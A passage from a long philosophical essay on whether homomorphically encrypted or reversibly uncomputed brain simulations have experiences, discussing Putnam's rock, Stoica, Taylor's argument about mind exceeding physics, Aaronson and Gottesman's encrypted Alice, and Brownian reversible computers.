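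He also objects that the extra minds would be deluded about the world and have no effect on it. His companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012), adds that they would undermine supervenience. These objections have little force against the machine with two keys. Each of its minds can have its own caller, so neither has to be deluded or powerless. Supervenience allows one physical state to fix the experiences of two minds, as long as the same state always fixes the same experiences.

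### Whether a secure scheme could hide a second mind

Wegloop and Vach chose each q by hand to make the ciphertexts match. They acknowledge that a secure scheme would pick q at random, but say that a random draw could still produce the values they chose. If such matches were common, any encrypted mind might share its ciphertexts with other minds that no one meant to run.

They would be extraordinarily rare. Suppose there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys and a brain state takes up 10¹⁵ bits, a figure chosen for illustration. Most strings of that length are noise, since the parts of a brain state have to fit together. Even if only one bit in a thousand could be predicted from the rest, one string in 2 to the power of a trillion would describe a possible brain state.

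If each wrong key turns the ciphertext into an effectively random string, the expected number of wrong keys that reveal a brain is 2¹²⁸ divided by 2 to the power of a trillion. This is practically zero, and would remain so even with a key of 16,384 random bits. Claude Shannon used this kind of counting in the 1940s to estimate how much ciphertext is needed to single out one key.

The argument works because the key is much shorter than the description of the mind. With a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message, any ciphertext can decrypt to any message of the same length, depending on the key.

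Neither counting nor noise rules out a second mind that someone adds on purpose. In the noisy scheme, 89 was the wrong key for numbers encrypted with 101, but a number can be chosen to encrypt a bit under each key. For example, 2,229 is 7 above a multiple of 101 and 4 above a multiple of 89, so it encrypts a 1 under 101 and a 0 under 89. Likewise, 1,518 is 3 above a multiple of 101 and 5 above a multiple of 89, so it encrypts a 1 under both. Their product, 3,383,622, is 21 above a multiple of 101 and 20 above a multiple of 89, so it decrypts to 1 under 101 and 0 under 89, the correct AND for each key.

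Someone could fill the whole memory with numbers like these and run two minds until the noise grew too large. To continue past that point, the machine would need an evaluation key that refreshed both. Whoever set this up would have to supply a starting state for each mind, so the second mind would be there because somebody had put it there. That makes the functionalist's answer much easier to accept.

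### Rocks, walls and boxes of sand

Wegloop and Vach anticipate the reply that both minds exist. They think this reply depends on a general rule that a computation creates every experience it can be interpreted as simulating. They argue that under this rule almost any physical process would produce a vast number of experiences, so running a particular simulation would not be a way to create a particular experience.

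Their example is a shaking box of sand. Each grain's position supplies some bits, such as whether the grain is in the left or right half of the box. Someone can record these bits before and after a shake, then select bits whose values match a simulation's input before the shake and its output after. This is easy with enough sand, because each bit either stayed 0, stayed 1, changed from 0 to 1, or changed from 1 to 0, and the person can pick as many of each kind as the match requires. A few thousand bits would usually be enough to match an input and output of 1,000 bits each.

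*The Cacophony Hypothesis*, a post on LessWrong, also concludes that simulations can't create new consciousnesses. A commenter on the post proposed a stricter test for a valid simulation, in which someone who understood its format must be able to use it to prove facts about the simulated person, such as their favourite ice cream flavour. The commenter thought an encrypted simulation would pass.

The sand is a much worse simulation than the machine with two keys. Someone chose the grains after seeing both the input and the output, and the same grains would give nonsense for a different input. The circuit above gives the right answer for all 262,144 pairs of nine-bit messages, with keys chosen before the run. A functionalist can accept two minds in that kind of machine and none in the sand, so the answer that Wegloop and Vach foresaw doesn't imply that experiences are everywhere.

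The sand example belongs to an older dispute. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of program with a limited number of states. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar. *Putnam, Searle and Bishop* (2016) quotes him adding that a big enough wall would run any program, including any program in the brain.

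Putnam's proof relies on the fact that a rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B, and we observe a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. If we label everything the rock does in the odd-numbered minutes A and everything it does in the even-numbered minutes B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the program requires. With other labels, it could go through the states of any other program.

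Chalmers answered that a rock might have done something else if conditions had been slightly different, and that Putnam's labels don't cover states the program never reached. But he also found a way to repair the proof. Suppose the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably goes through a sequence of states) and a dial (any part that stays where it is set). The clock makes the sequence reliable, and other settings of the dial supply states for the parts of the program that never ran. Such a rock implements every automaton of this simple kind.

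Chalmers concluded that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states have no parts. A brain's state consists of billions of parts that affect one another. For the rock to fake a program like that, each of its parts would have to record the previous state of every other part. With only three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. A rock faking a brain this way would have to be larger than the known universe within a fraction of a second.

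Bishop rejects the requirement about unused cases and makes a more modest version of Putnam's claim, in which a rock need only match one run of a program with known inputs. In *Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, Petroncini suggests an answer that doesn't depend on unused cases. A computer's designers decide which voltages count as 1 before anyone runs a program, but only someone who already knows the computation can write the labels for the rock. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes the related point that if such labels were enough, a list of whole numbers would implement any program, because the number N could stand for step N. Encrypted minds pass Petroncini's test because the key holder chooses the key in advance.

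Philosophers still disagree about exactly how to define implementation. Sprevak (2012) argues in *Three challenges to Chalmers on computational implementation* that Chalmers's conditions don't block the arguments about rocks and walls. According to *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, nearly everyone in the field rejects the idea that everything performs almost any computation, because it would make claims about computing trivial.

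Curtis-Trudel (2024) is less worried, arguing in *Computation in Context* that once we settle on a way of regarding a system as a computer, saying which program it runs is still informative. That may be enough for computer science, but when applied to experience it faces the same objection as the observer-relative version of Aaronson's proposal.

### Stoica's hidden alternatives

Wegloop and Vach's argument requires a specially prepared ciphertext. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023), the physicist Cristi Stoica argues that ordinary computers are just as ambiguous. He says that a computer running a program on one input also runs it on every other input, so it can't think unambiguously even about a number.

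His proof assumes that the computer keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never repeats. A program with n bits of input then has 2ⁿ possible histories. They never merge, because the saved inputs differ, and none returns to an earlier state, because the clock never repeats. Someone can therefore swap the labels on two histories, reading each moment of one as the corresponding moment of the other. Under the new labels, the computer still follows the program, including for inputs it didn't receive.

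Stoica demonstrates this with three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, which two friends want to share equally. The program checks only the split in which one friend gets everything, and outputs a difference of 60 cents. A decoding step converts this result into the result for any other split. If that friend keeps only one 5-cent coin and the 25-cent coin, the decoded difference is zero, so the split is fair.

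In ordinary arithmetic, the decoding step is

60 − 2 × (5 + 5 + 10 + 10) = 0.

The decoding adds up the coins that change hands and subtracts twice their value, which is most of the work of checking the new split. Stoica anticipates the objection that he is undoing the computation and repeating it with another input. He replies that he applies the decoding directly, as one step. But that step still contains the coins' values and adds them up. He also concedes that extracting all 2ⁿ results would take time proportional to 2ⁿ, which suggests that the original run hadn't already done the work.

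Stoica's thought experiment about an AI has the same problem. A server runs an AI that solves these puzzles and adds a remark, for example that seven reminds it of Snow White. Many clients happen to send the same ciphertext under different keys, so the server processes it only once. Each client decrypts a different result with a different remark, and Stoica infers that the AI had all these thoughts at once.

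However, computing Stoica's decryption key amounts to running the server backwards to its starting state, changing the input, and running it forwards again. If anyone thinks of Snow White, it could well happen during that computation. With the keys 3 and 5, by contrast, reading each output bit takes one division, however long the program was. Stoica could reply that the relabelling exists mathematically even if nobody computes it, so this objection depends on there being some limit on how hard an interpretation can be to compute.

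Chalmers's conditions give another reason to reject the relabelling, which swaps whole states without respecting the machine's parts. Stoica objects that if a machine had to share the structure of the program it runs, no universal computer could exist, since a simple machine couldn't simulate a machine with more symbols. But Chalmers requires only that each component have its own region, which can be a block of many memory cells. Stoica allows that minds may depend on structure, though he wouldn't then call them computations. Chalmers could accept much of this and disagree mainly about whether to call such minds computations.

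Stoica also argues that you can tell your own mind isn't a computation. If it were, he says, your brain would host every relabelled version of you, and most of them would have absurd beliefs, such as living on the tenth floor of a one-storey house. Your beliefs are fairly consistent, which would be very unlikely if you were a random pick from all these minds. He calculates that someone who began by giving even odds to whether minds are computations should become almost certain that they aren't. But he assumes that relabelling produces minds and that you are equally likely to be any of them. A functionalist who rejects the relabelling has no reason to accept either assumption.

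### Theories that tie experience to the hardware

Wegloop and Vach suggest that experience may belong to physical processes, not to the computations we use to describe them. The machine with two keys would then have whatever experience goes with its circuits, and neither key would reveal that experience. They note that this fits panpsychism, the view that every physical process has some experience. Copying a mind's physical processes closely enough would also copy its experiences.

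Searle's biological naturalism is more restrictive. He compared experience to digestion, which happens in a stomach but not in a computer model of one. Harnad (2012), replying to Chalmers in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition without having that structure, just as it can with a furnace. A functionalist would agree about stomachs and furnaces but deny that experience depends on material the way digestion and heat do.

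Searle's Chinese room thought experiment resembles an encrypted computation. Someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols they can't read. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and encrypting the symbols wouldn't change that conclusion. Chalmers replies, as he does about the demon updating marks on paper, that the symbols may support a mind separate from the person's.

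For Searle, it also makes no difference whether an ordinary computer runs the simulation reversibly or undoes it afterwards. He thought that things other than neurons might produce experience, but a machine would need the brain's causal powers as well as its program.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a way to estimate how much experience a physical system has. It measures how much the system's parts constrain one another's past and future states, beyond what they would do separately. Its supporters expect conventional processors to score very low whatever software they run, because of how their circuits are connected.

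Encryption gives a processor more arithmetic to do but does not change those connections. On this theory, an encrypted brain simulation should therefore have about as much experience as an unencrypted one, or as a spreadsheet on the same processor. A chip designed for encrypted arithmetic might score differently, but it would also do so when running an encrypted spreadsheet.

The theory is also incompatible with the functionalist's answer to Wegloop and Vach. It holds that when overlapping sets of parts could each have an experience, only the most integrated set does, so two readings of the same circuits can't count as two minds.

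Rewinding a simulation on an ordinary processor would likewise just run another program on the same circuits, with about as little experience as the forward run. A truly reversible computer would need different circuits, so it could score higher or lower than an ordinary one even if both ran the same mind.

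## Whether a mind must be readable from its physical state

If an encrypted mind has experiences and nobody has the key, even a complete physical description of the machine won't let anyone work out in a realistic time what the mind is thinking. Functionalists who accept encrypted minds can treat this as a fact about how hard codes are to break. Kosoy takes it as a reason to think that the encrypted computation has no experiences. Taylor takes it as evidence that there is more to reality than physics.

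### What the encrypted mind would know

Taylor's argument, published as jessicata, has two more steps, which start from the conclusion that a mind stays conscious after someone destroys the only key. Step 10 imagines an observer who knows the complete physical state of the universe and can compute as fast as physics allows, which on standard theories is as fast as a quantum computer.

A procedure counts as efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For a 128-bit key (n = 128), a procedure that takes n³ steps needs about two million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 3 × 10³⁸. If the encryption is secure, no efficient procedure can work out the mind's beliefs from the physical state.

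The mind itself has no such difficulty. It might believe there is a wall behind it, or know the solution to a puzzle that the observer couldn't solve in a billion years. Supervenience still holds, so some function maps each physical state to the right mental state, but the observer can't efficiently compute that function. Taylor describes this as mind exceeding physics "epistemically".

The observer might try to get around the encryption by looking for the key in the past, since somebody must have generated it. Taylor answers that your mind today can depend on the distant past only through traces that still exist around you. A commenter raised a harder version of the problem, in which the laws of physics are reversible and an observer who knows the state of the whole universe can run them backwards until the key reappears. On a large enough quantum computer this could count as efficient,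 because the work would depend on the size and age of the universe and wouldn't grow exponentially with the length of the key.

Taylor replied that someone could destroy the key very far away, where the resulting heat might spread out or fall into a black hole, and that a mind's experiences shouldn't depend on anything so distant. This reply narrows step 10 to the claim that complete knowledge of the machine and its surroundings doesn't efficiently reveal the mind, though complete knowledge of the universe might. The narrower claim is enough for anyone who agreed in step 9 that experience depends only on local facts.

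### Three ways out

In step 11, Taylor asks what connects the mind's beliefs to everything else if physics doesn't efficiently determine them. Taylor uses "physics" to mean whatever the inhabitants of a universe could in principle find out about it. Reality also includes anything they couldn't find out. If our universe were a simulation, for example, the computer running it would be part of reality but not our physics.

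One possibility is that mind exceeds reality. In that case, someone who knew everything real and could compute as fast as reality still couldn't efficiently work out the encrypted mind's beliefs. Taylor finds this the least intuitive option. It seems to require a huge extra computation to turn the ciphertexts into experiences, with nowhere in reality for that computation to happen.

Or reality might have more computing power than physics does. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, can run any ordinary program. If creatures living in such a grid encrypted their messages with RSA, we could read the messages on a quantum computer, although nothing in their world could do so efficiently. Whatever underlies our world might similarly be able to read encrypted minds.

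Taylor's remaining option is that reality contains more information than physics does. Facts about what a mind believes would then exist alongside the facts about particles, so nothing would have to extract them. Physicists leave such high-level facts out of their descriptions because one can reconstruct them in principle, but encryption makes the reconstruction infeasible. Taylor loosely compares this option to HashLife, a program that speeds up the Game of Life by keeping track of large patterns as well as single cells.

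Taylor accepts that reality probably exceeds physics, in computing power or in information, which would make strict physicalism false. She thinks it would be dogmatic to be confident about which of the two it is. She finds the fewest conceptual problems with extra computing power, but it leaves open why we find ourselves in a universe limited to quantum computing. She later told a commenter that extra information was reasonably likely.

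### Rainbows and encrypted recipes

One commenter compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The state of the air, the water and the light determines how a rainbow looks to someone watching it. Even with a quantum computer, an observer might not be able to calculate its exact appearance from the particles in a reasonable time, but nobody concludes from this that rainbows involve something beyond physics. The commenter thought Taylor had confused what physics determines with what someone can efficiently work out from it.

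Taylor replied that nothing about a rainbow seems hard in the way that encryption is. Reconstructing a small animal's anatomy from a scan of its cells would take a lot of work, but none of it clearly needs exponential time. Even with turbulence, the main difficulty is predicting future flow, since one can read the present flow from the molecules' present positions. If rainbows turned out to be as hard to reconstruct as encrypted minds, Taylor would draw the same conclusion about them.

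Taylor is probably right about rainbows, but an encrypted recipe is a better example. Suppose someone carves the ciphertext and the public key into a stone and destroys the secret key. The carving determines the recipe, although nobody can feasibly recover it, and few people would infer that there is more to the stone than physics. Taylor allows that one could deny that an ordinary encrypted fact is really there, but she thinks it is much harder to say this about a belief, because the mind that has the belief is aware of it.

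This awareness is also why Taylor cares about efficiency. If you come across the result of a hard computation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, you assume some computer did the work. Taylor likewise expects experiences to come from some reasonably efficient process, and asks where that process happens.

A functionalist can answer that it happens on the machine, which starts with an encrypted brain state and computes each state from the one before. Decrypting the ciphertexts is infeasible, but the mind never has to do that. Another commenter made a similar point, that a brain has its own computing power and shouldn't need any more to make its experiences real. If so, no computation is missing, and none of Taylor's three ways out is needed.

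J Bostock, commenting on jessicata's post, was happy to accept that mind exceeds reality. He saw no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents easy to compute. He also doubted that encryption makes the task much harder, because it only maps one set of states onto another. An observer who could find the right high-level description of an ordinary brain might also find it for an encrypted one.

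Taylor replied that encryption probably makes it infeasible to find that description. A further comment explained that someone studying an ordinary brain can watch signals arrive from the senses and notice when the brain returns to a state much like an earlier one, but that under encryption the signals, the surroundings and the repeated states all look like fresh noise.

### Looking from inside

Livengood's idea of adding a second person to the encryption would let the observer get past the noise. The observer would encrypt a copy of themselves under the same key, and the copy could examine the mind's every thought. To see several minds with different keys, the observer would need nested layers of encryption. Taylor replied that mind would still exceed physics, because an observer inside the encryption is no longer working from basic physics alone.

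The observer may not need to encrypt anything. In the whole-number scheme, the plain numbers 0 and 1 decrypt to 0 and 1 under any key, since each is its own remainder. In the polynomial scheme, a pair with C₁ = 0 and C₂ = 1,000,000·m decrypts to m under any key. The observer could therefore feed in their own brain state unencrypted, and anything the copy computed from the mind's ciphertexts would still be encrypted.

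The story of Alice and her emails, which Aaronson retold in 2022, came from Daniel Gottesman, a physicist who works on quantum computing. Alice has the public key for the homomorphically encrypted emails, but she can't decrypt them in less than exponential time. She scans her brain into a computer, destroying the original. The computer encrypts the simulated Alice under the same key as the emails and then simulates her reading them. Homomorphic encryption lets the encrypted Alice and the encrypted emails interact, which an ordinary cipher would not. If the simulated Alice has experiences, she sees the emails in plain text after a reasonable amount of computing.

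She can't tell anyone outside what they say. The ciphertexts look random whatever she does, so she can't signal even a single bit. If she could, her program would be a fast way to break the encryption. Aaronson says she can escape only by forgetting what she learned.

One reader asked whether a mind could choose to make itself readable. Aaronson answered that this would require obfuscation, which means publishing a working program while hiding how it works. The program would have to print the mind's entire history if its answer began with "LET ME OUT!" and print garbage otherwise. But a theorem rules out perfect obfuscation of arbitrary programs. Aaronson thought the same proof would rule out a perfectly secure exit for any mind that could carry out arbitrary computations.

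### Did Alice solve a hard problem?

The story seems to conflict with the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis. A careful version of the thesis states that a standard quantum computer can calculate the observable results of any physics experiment with at most a polynomial slowdown compared with running the experiment. Suppose uploading Alice is the experiment and the text of the emails is what she observes. Alice gets this result quickly, but no quantum computer can calculate it efficiently.

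Aaronson treats the story as a reductio ad absurdum, because he suspects that few people would think it refuted the thesis, which is a claim about physics. From the outside, the process is just a long, ordinary computation. If the operators sent in a simulated Mars rover instead of Alice, nobody would be tempted to say that the thesis had failed. People are tempted in Alice's case because they think the simulated Alice really sees the emails and is still the same person. Aaronson concludes that the puzzle belongs to the philosophy of mind.

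Gottesman's target was physicist Leonard Susskind's thought experiment about black holes. Physicists believe that an anti-de Sitter universe has an equivalent description, without gravity, on its boundary. Translating between the two descriptions seems easy for most regions but exponentially hard for the inside of a black hole. In the thought experiment, Alice receives the boundary description of a universe with a black hole, uploads herself into a quantum computer that simulates it, and jumps in. She sees what is inside, but getting the answer out would take exponential time. The parallel isn't perfect, since Aaronson couldn't think of anything in the black hole that corresponds to a decryption key. Susskind agreed with Gottesman that the thesis survives if it is formulated correctly.

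Another reader, Matt Leifer, asked what would happen if everyone joined Alice. The operators could encrypt every conscious being on Earth, or at least those who wanted to know the answer, and Alice could tell them what the emails said. Aaronson replied that the significance of this might depend on whether anything inside the encryption is conscious.

Gottesman thought the thesis would survive even then. He wrote that the hard problem is to decrypt information about the message, not to learn it. Usually nobody can do one without the other, but Alice and her companions would learn what the emails said without decrypting them. He added that cryptographers often discover that their definition of security doesn't mean exactly what they thought.

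*Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) considers a universe that runs under homomorphic encryption. Its inhabitants would find orderly laws of physics and have no way to tell that they were encrypted. The beings running the computer would see only noise if they lost the key. Wolpert points out that our own universe could be like this, and that we could be running an encrypted simulation of ourselves that we can't read.

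Leifer's question makes it hard to treat readability as a condition for experience. Before the move, nobody can read Alice's thoughts. Afterwards she can discuss them with everyone she knows, although the computer may be simulating her in the same way. Whether a mind is readable can therefore depend on where the reader is, and it would be odd if Alice's pain depended on which side of the encryption her friends were on.

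### Interpretations that do all the work

Functionalists still need a rule that excludes minds in rocks and waterfalls. One proposal is that an interpretation counts only if it is feasible to compute. If this rule also excluded encrypted minds, readability would matter after all.

Aaronson defended a version of the proposal in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), using the example of a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a final state, so if someone labels the initial states with chess positions and the final states with good moves, the waterfall seems to find the moves. But to get any help from it, a player would need one procedure to turn a position into an initial state and another to turn the final state into a move.

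Aaronson conjectures that these procedures would do all the chess computation themselves. For any chess program that uses a waterfall, there would be an equally good program that doesn't, and it would need similar time and memory.

Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they define the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They count a problem among the hardest if a program that can look up its answers can solve every other problem in the class, but they restrict that program to a weaker kind of computer, such as one with very little working memory. If any polynomial-time program were allowed, it could ignore the answers and solve the other problem by itself, so every problem would qualify. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson concludes that a claim that two computations are equivalent is empty unless one can translate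 between them with less computing power than the computations need.

The philosopher Jeff Buechner had already used complexity theory against arguments of this kind in his 2008 book *Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*. As Hensel and Miłkowski (2014) explain in *Jeff Buechner, Gödel, Putnam, and Functionalism*, he reasoned that if any mapping between physical states and the steps of a computation were enough for a system to count as computing, the system could compute every function in the same amount of time. Complexity theory shows that some functions take far longer than others, so such a mapping can't be enough. Someone who believes that rocks compute might reply that the mapping took a long time to prepare, but in that case whoever prepared it did the computing.

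An encrypted mind passes this test easily if the key is available, because in a compact scheme the translation takes far less work than the simulation. A key holder with a slow laptop could use the machine to find out what the person would think, which nobody could do with a waterfall.

Nobody can read an encrypted mind from its physical state without the key. A reader called Peter asked Aaronson whether the existence of a short key is enough to distinguish an encrypted mind from a waterfall, even if he could never find the key. He also asked about a key that someone had provably destroyed.

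The answer depends on whether the rule requires a feasible translation to exist or requires someone to be able to find it.

| System | Is there a short, fast translation? | Could someone without a key find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brain simulation | Yes | Yes, with enough study |
| Encrypted simulation, key in a drawer | Yes | No |
| Encrypted simulation, key destroyed | Yes | No |
| Waterfall | Almost certainly not | No |

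The conjecture about waterfalls implies that a waterfall is no use to any possible chess program, including those nobody will ever write, which is why Aaronson can call his test independent of the observer. For an encrypted mind, a useful program does exist, the decryption procedure with the right key written into it. Destroying every copy of the key doesn't change this, because the program exists as a mathematical object whether or not anyone can write it down.

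If the rule limits the translation's length as well as its running time, "feasible with the key" is enough. Without a limit on length, even a waterfall would pass the test, because the translation program could contain a list of all the answers. Allowing the key doesn't create this problem, because a key is far too short to contain a year of someone's thoughts. Requiring that someone be able to find the key would make the existence of a mind depend on what people know, much as Kosoy's verdict depends on whether Alice herself knows the key.

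This also makes step 10 less surprising. Every encrypted mind has its own fast procedure for reading its beliefs from the machine, but if the encryption is secure, no single fast procedure works on all such machines without their keys. Taylor infers from this that mind exceeds physics. But supervenience requires only that the physical facts determine the mental ones, which they can do even if there is no universal method for reading minds.

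### What the argument assumes about cryptography

Step 10 depends on the encryption being secure. Taylor noted in 2025 that nobody had proved this, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The argument also assumes that physics doesn't allow a quantum computer, or anything stronger, that could break the encryption.

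Luowen, a reader of Aaronson's post, pointed out that the known homomorphic schemes that might withstand quantum computers relied either on the Learning With Errors problem or on kinds of obfuscation that nobody yet knew how to make safe against quantum computers. Today's practical schemes rely on Ring Learning With Errors, a version of the same problem. One can picture this problem with a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attacker gets a point slightly off the grid and has to find the grid point it came from.

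A successful attack on one of these schemes wouldn't necessarily refute step 10. Suppose a method halved the effective length of every key. The work of breaking a 128-bit key would fall from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which a large organisation could manage. But the work would still grow exponentially with the key's length, so doubling the length would restore the original security. Taylor's argument requires only that the work grow faster than any fixed power of the key's length.

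A fast quantum algorithm for Learning With Errors would be much more damaging. An observer could read any mind whose encryption relied on that problem, and step 10 would fail unless cryptographers could build homomorphic encryption on a different one. Alice could bring the contents of the emails out with her, but she would have no reason to go in, because anyone with a quantum computer could decrypt them.

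## Whether a mind run backwards has experiences

Uncomputing a simulated mind takes the machine back through the mind's states in reverse order and leaves them readable, unlike encryption, which hides the states but keeps their order. Suppose a simulated woman sips her coffee, burns her tongue and puts the cup down. When the machine uncomputes this, its memory goes from the state in which the cup is back on the table to the one in which her tongue hurts, and then to the one before she takes a sip.

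She might feel the burn again, exactly as she did the first time. She might have a reversed experience of some kind, in which the pain comes before the sip. Or she might feel nothing, if a program run backwards is no longer the program that gave her a mind. (On Aaronson's proposal, she feels nothing in either direction.)

### Corbin's argument from symmetry

In 2001 Corbin asked the Extropians whether a mind run backwards has experiences, and thought that it would have the same experience again. Corbin argued that un-calculating is exactly what would happen if the arrow of time reversed, and that nothing makes one direction of time the real one because the laws of physics work equally well in either. Un-experiencing something pleasant would therefore be just as pleasant as experiencing it.

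The argument reminded another member, Jim Fehlinger, of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a simulated man called Paul counts aloud while a computer works through ten seconds of his life in reverse order. The computer starts with his final brain state, which contains memories of the seconds before it. Corbin replied that this isn't reversible computing. If the states of a mind are A, B, C, D and E, Egan's computer runs from D to E, then from C to D, and so on, so each slice still runs forwards. A reversible computer running backwards goes through E, D, C, B, A. A functionalist can therefore accept that Paul has experiences but deny that a mind has them while a reversible computer is uncomputing it.

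Corbin's argument also applies to fewer machines than it seems to. When a laptop uncomputes, it runs a second program, the inverse of the first, forwards in time. If its physics ran backwards, heat would flow into it from the room, but it gives off more heat instead.

The argument does fit a computer made of frictionless billiard balls, because reversing each ball's velocity makes the balls retrace their paths. But the physical states still differ slightly on the way back, since each ball passes the same places moving in the opposite direction. A functionalist who looks only at the balls' positions can ignore this difference, but it matters to someone who ties experience to the full physical state.

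### A computer that wanders

In his reply, Finney pointed out that a reversible computer may not keep to one direction. He had in mind the Brownian computer. Bennett explained in *The Thermodynamics of Computation* (1982) that its parts fit together loosely enough for heat to jiggle them but can move only along the path of the computation.

Without any driving force, a step forwards and a step back are equally likely. Write each step as s = +1 or −1, so that after t steps the machine's position is

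X = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₜ.

Squaring this gives t terms like s₁², each equal to 1, and many terms like s₁s₂, which average to zero. The average of X² is therefore t, and the machine's typical distance from its starting point is √t, the figure Finney gave the list. To get 1,000 steps ahead, it needs about 1,000² steps, or a million. Since there are only 1,000 stages, it crosses each one about 1,000 times on average.

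Almost half of these crossings go backwards. If the machine can't back up past its starting state, it crosses a stage in the middle about 500 times forwards and 499 times backwards before it first reaches the end. It crosses the first stage about twice as often, and the last stage only once.

Hanson noted that a useful machine would need at least a slight forward bias. If it dissipates energy ε per step, it takes e^(ε/kT) forward steps for every backward one. At ε = 0.1kT, it takes about 11 steps forward for every 10 back, so 1,000 steps of net progress require about 21,000 steps in total. According to Bennett, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA dissipates about 20kT per step in bacteria, which makes backward steps rarer than one in a hundred million. A firing neuron dissipates about 10¹¹kT, so brains don't move back and forth like this.

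A mind on an undriven computer wouldn't notice the computer moving back and forth through its steps. Whenever the computer returns to stage 500, its memory is exactly as it was on the first visit. The mind couldn't count the visits, because the count would be part of that memory and each backward step would undo it. It would remember its thoughts in order, with no reversals between them. Finney told readers that if our universe ran on a Brownian computer, they might have un-read and re-read his message half a dozen times.

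This led him to doubt that it always makes sense to ask when an experience occurs. He wrote that we have evidence only that the computation existed and reached its end. Nobody can find out what it feels like to lose a memory through a backward step, because a person asked afterwards will answer as if the step had never happened. Corbin agreed about how the machine would wander but still counted each repeated pass as more experience.

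Others on the list objected to the example. Eugene Leitl argued, and Hanson agreed, that a computer is reversible if no two of its states lead to the same next state, and that this doesn't imply a random walk. Corbin added that the billiard-ball computer runs straight through from start to finish.

But Bennett's paper gives reasons to take the wandering machine more seriously than the straight one. Each collision between balls roughly doubles any error in their paths, so an initial error of one part in 10¹⁵ ruins the computation after a few dozen collisions. Even without that error, the shifting gravity of turbulent gas in nearby stars would ruin it within a few hundred. Engineers could keep correcting the paths, but that would use energy and make the machine irreversible.

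In Finney's puzzle, each step is a little bubble of experience, whereas Corbin suggested that a feeling is a long computation. Suppose the burn takes a million steps. The chance that an undriven machine takes a million backward steps in a row is one in 2 to the power of a million, and the chance of a million forward steps in a row is the same, so it will practically never run the burn straight through in either direction. Someone who thinks the woman feels the burn anyway has to ignore the detours and consider only the path that remains. The experience then belongs to the computation as a whole, much as Finney thought.

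### Brains in reverse

Philosophers have argued about the same question with living brains. Maroney (2007), in *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?*, quotes the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, might be falling in some regions of the universe. Living beings there would call the low-entropy end of time the past, as we do, and wouldn't notice anything odd. Boltzmann compared this to the way people in different places on Earth call different directions "down".

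Tim Maudlin takes the opposite view in *The Metaphysics Within Physics* (2007). He considers a duplicate of you whose every particle retraces the motions of yours in reverse, so that light leaves its eyes and signals travel from its brain to its retinas. Maudlin denies that this duplicate must have any mental states, and the processes in its body are indeed very unlike any we know to accompany experience.

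Maudlin also holds that time has an intrinsic direction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Arrow of Time* contrasts this with an extrinsic arrow, which would consist only in how things happen to unfold, such as eggs breaking and coffee cooling. If Maudlin is right, your life and your duplicate's are different physical histories, so one could include experiences and the other not without violating supervenience.

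The philosopher Huw Price doubts that time has such a direction. Claudio Mazzola quotes his argument that unless something objective makes one direction of time the positive one, there is no fact about which way the hands of a clock are really moving. If so, a world in which everything runs backwards is just our world with the time axis labelled the other way round, and relabelling can't remove an experience such as a toothache. Price's *The Flow of Time* presents the disagreement about backward brains as one between Maudlin and Boltzmann. Mazzola finds Maudlin's reply to Price's argument inadequate but thinks a different objection works better.

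Someone who agrees with Maudlin about the duplicate doesn't have to believe that time flows. Price, in *Looking for good questions about 'Time's arrow'*, treats the claims that the present moment is special, that time flows and that time has a direction as independent. Telling the two histories apart requires only that time has a direction.

The woman with the coffee is a harder case than the duplicate, because the operators reverse only her computer, while in the room around it clocks still run forwards and real coffee still cools. Someone who agrees with Price could point to a real difference between her two runs, since only one goes in the same direction as events in the room. But then her pain would depend on which way the clocks outside were going, although they have no effect on the machine. Anyone who thinks, as Taylor argued about the distant key, that experience depends only on local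 facts has reason to reject this and side with Corbin.

An intrinsic direction would allow the two runs to differ in experience, but wouldn't show that they do. Someone who thinks the backward run has no experience still has to explain what about its steps prevents it.

### What the backward steps cause

Chalmers's definition requires each state to lead reliably to the program's next state, but in an uncomputation each state leads to the previous one. Maroney notes that reversing a reversible logical operation gives its inverse, and that a general-purpose computer run backwards is no longer a general-purpose computer.

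A three-bit machine shows how much this can change. The bits represent what the woman sees, remembers and does. The first gate flips the memory bit if the sight bit is 1. The second flips the action bit if the memory bit is 1. To run backwards, the machine applies the same gates in the opposite order.

| Run (bits: sight, memory, action) | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
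| Forwards | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Forwards, with sight changed to 0 at the start | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Backwards | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Backwards, with sight changed to 0 at the start | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

When the machine runs forwards, what she sees determines what she does. When it runs backwards, the action bit ends at 0 whatever she sees, because memory acts on the action bit before sight acts on memory. Sight still controls memory and memory still controls action, but the chain from sight to action is broken. This matters to functionalists because they define perceptions and pains by chains like this one.

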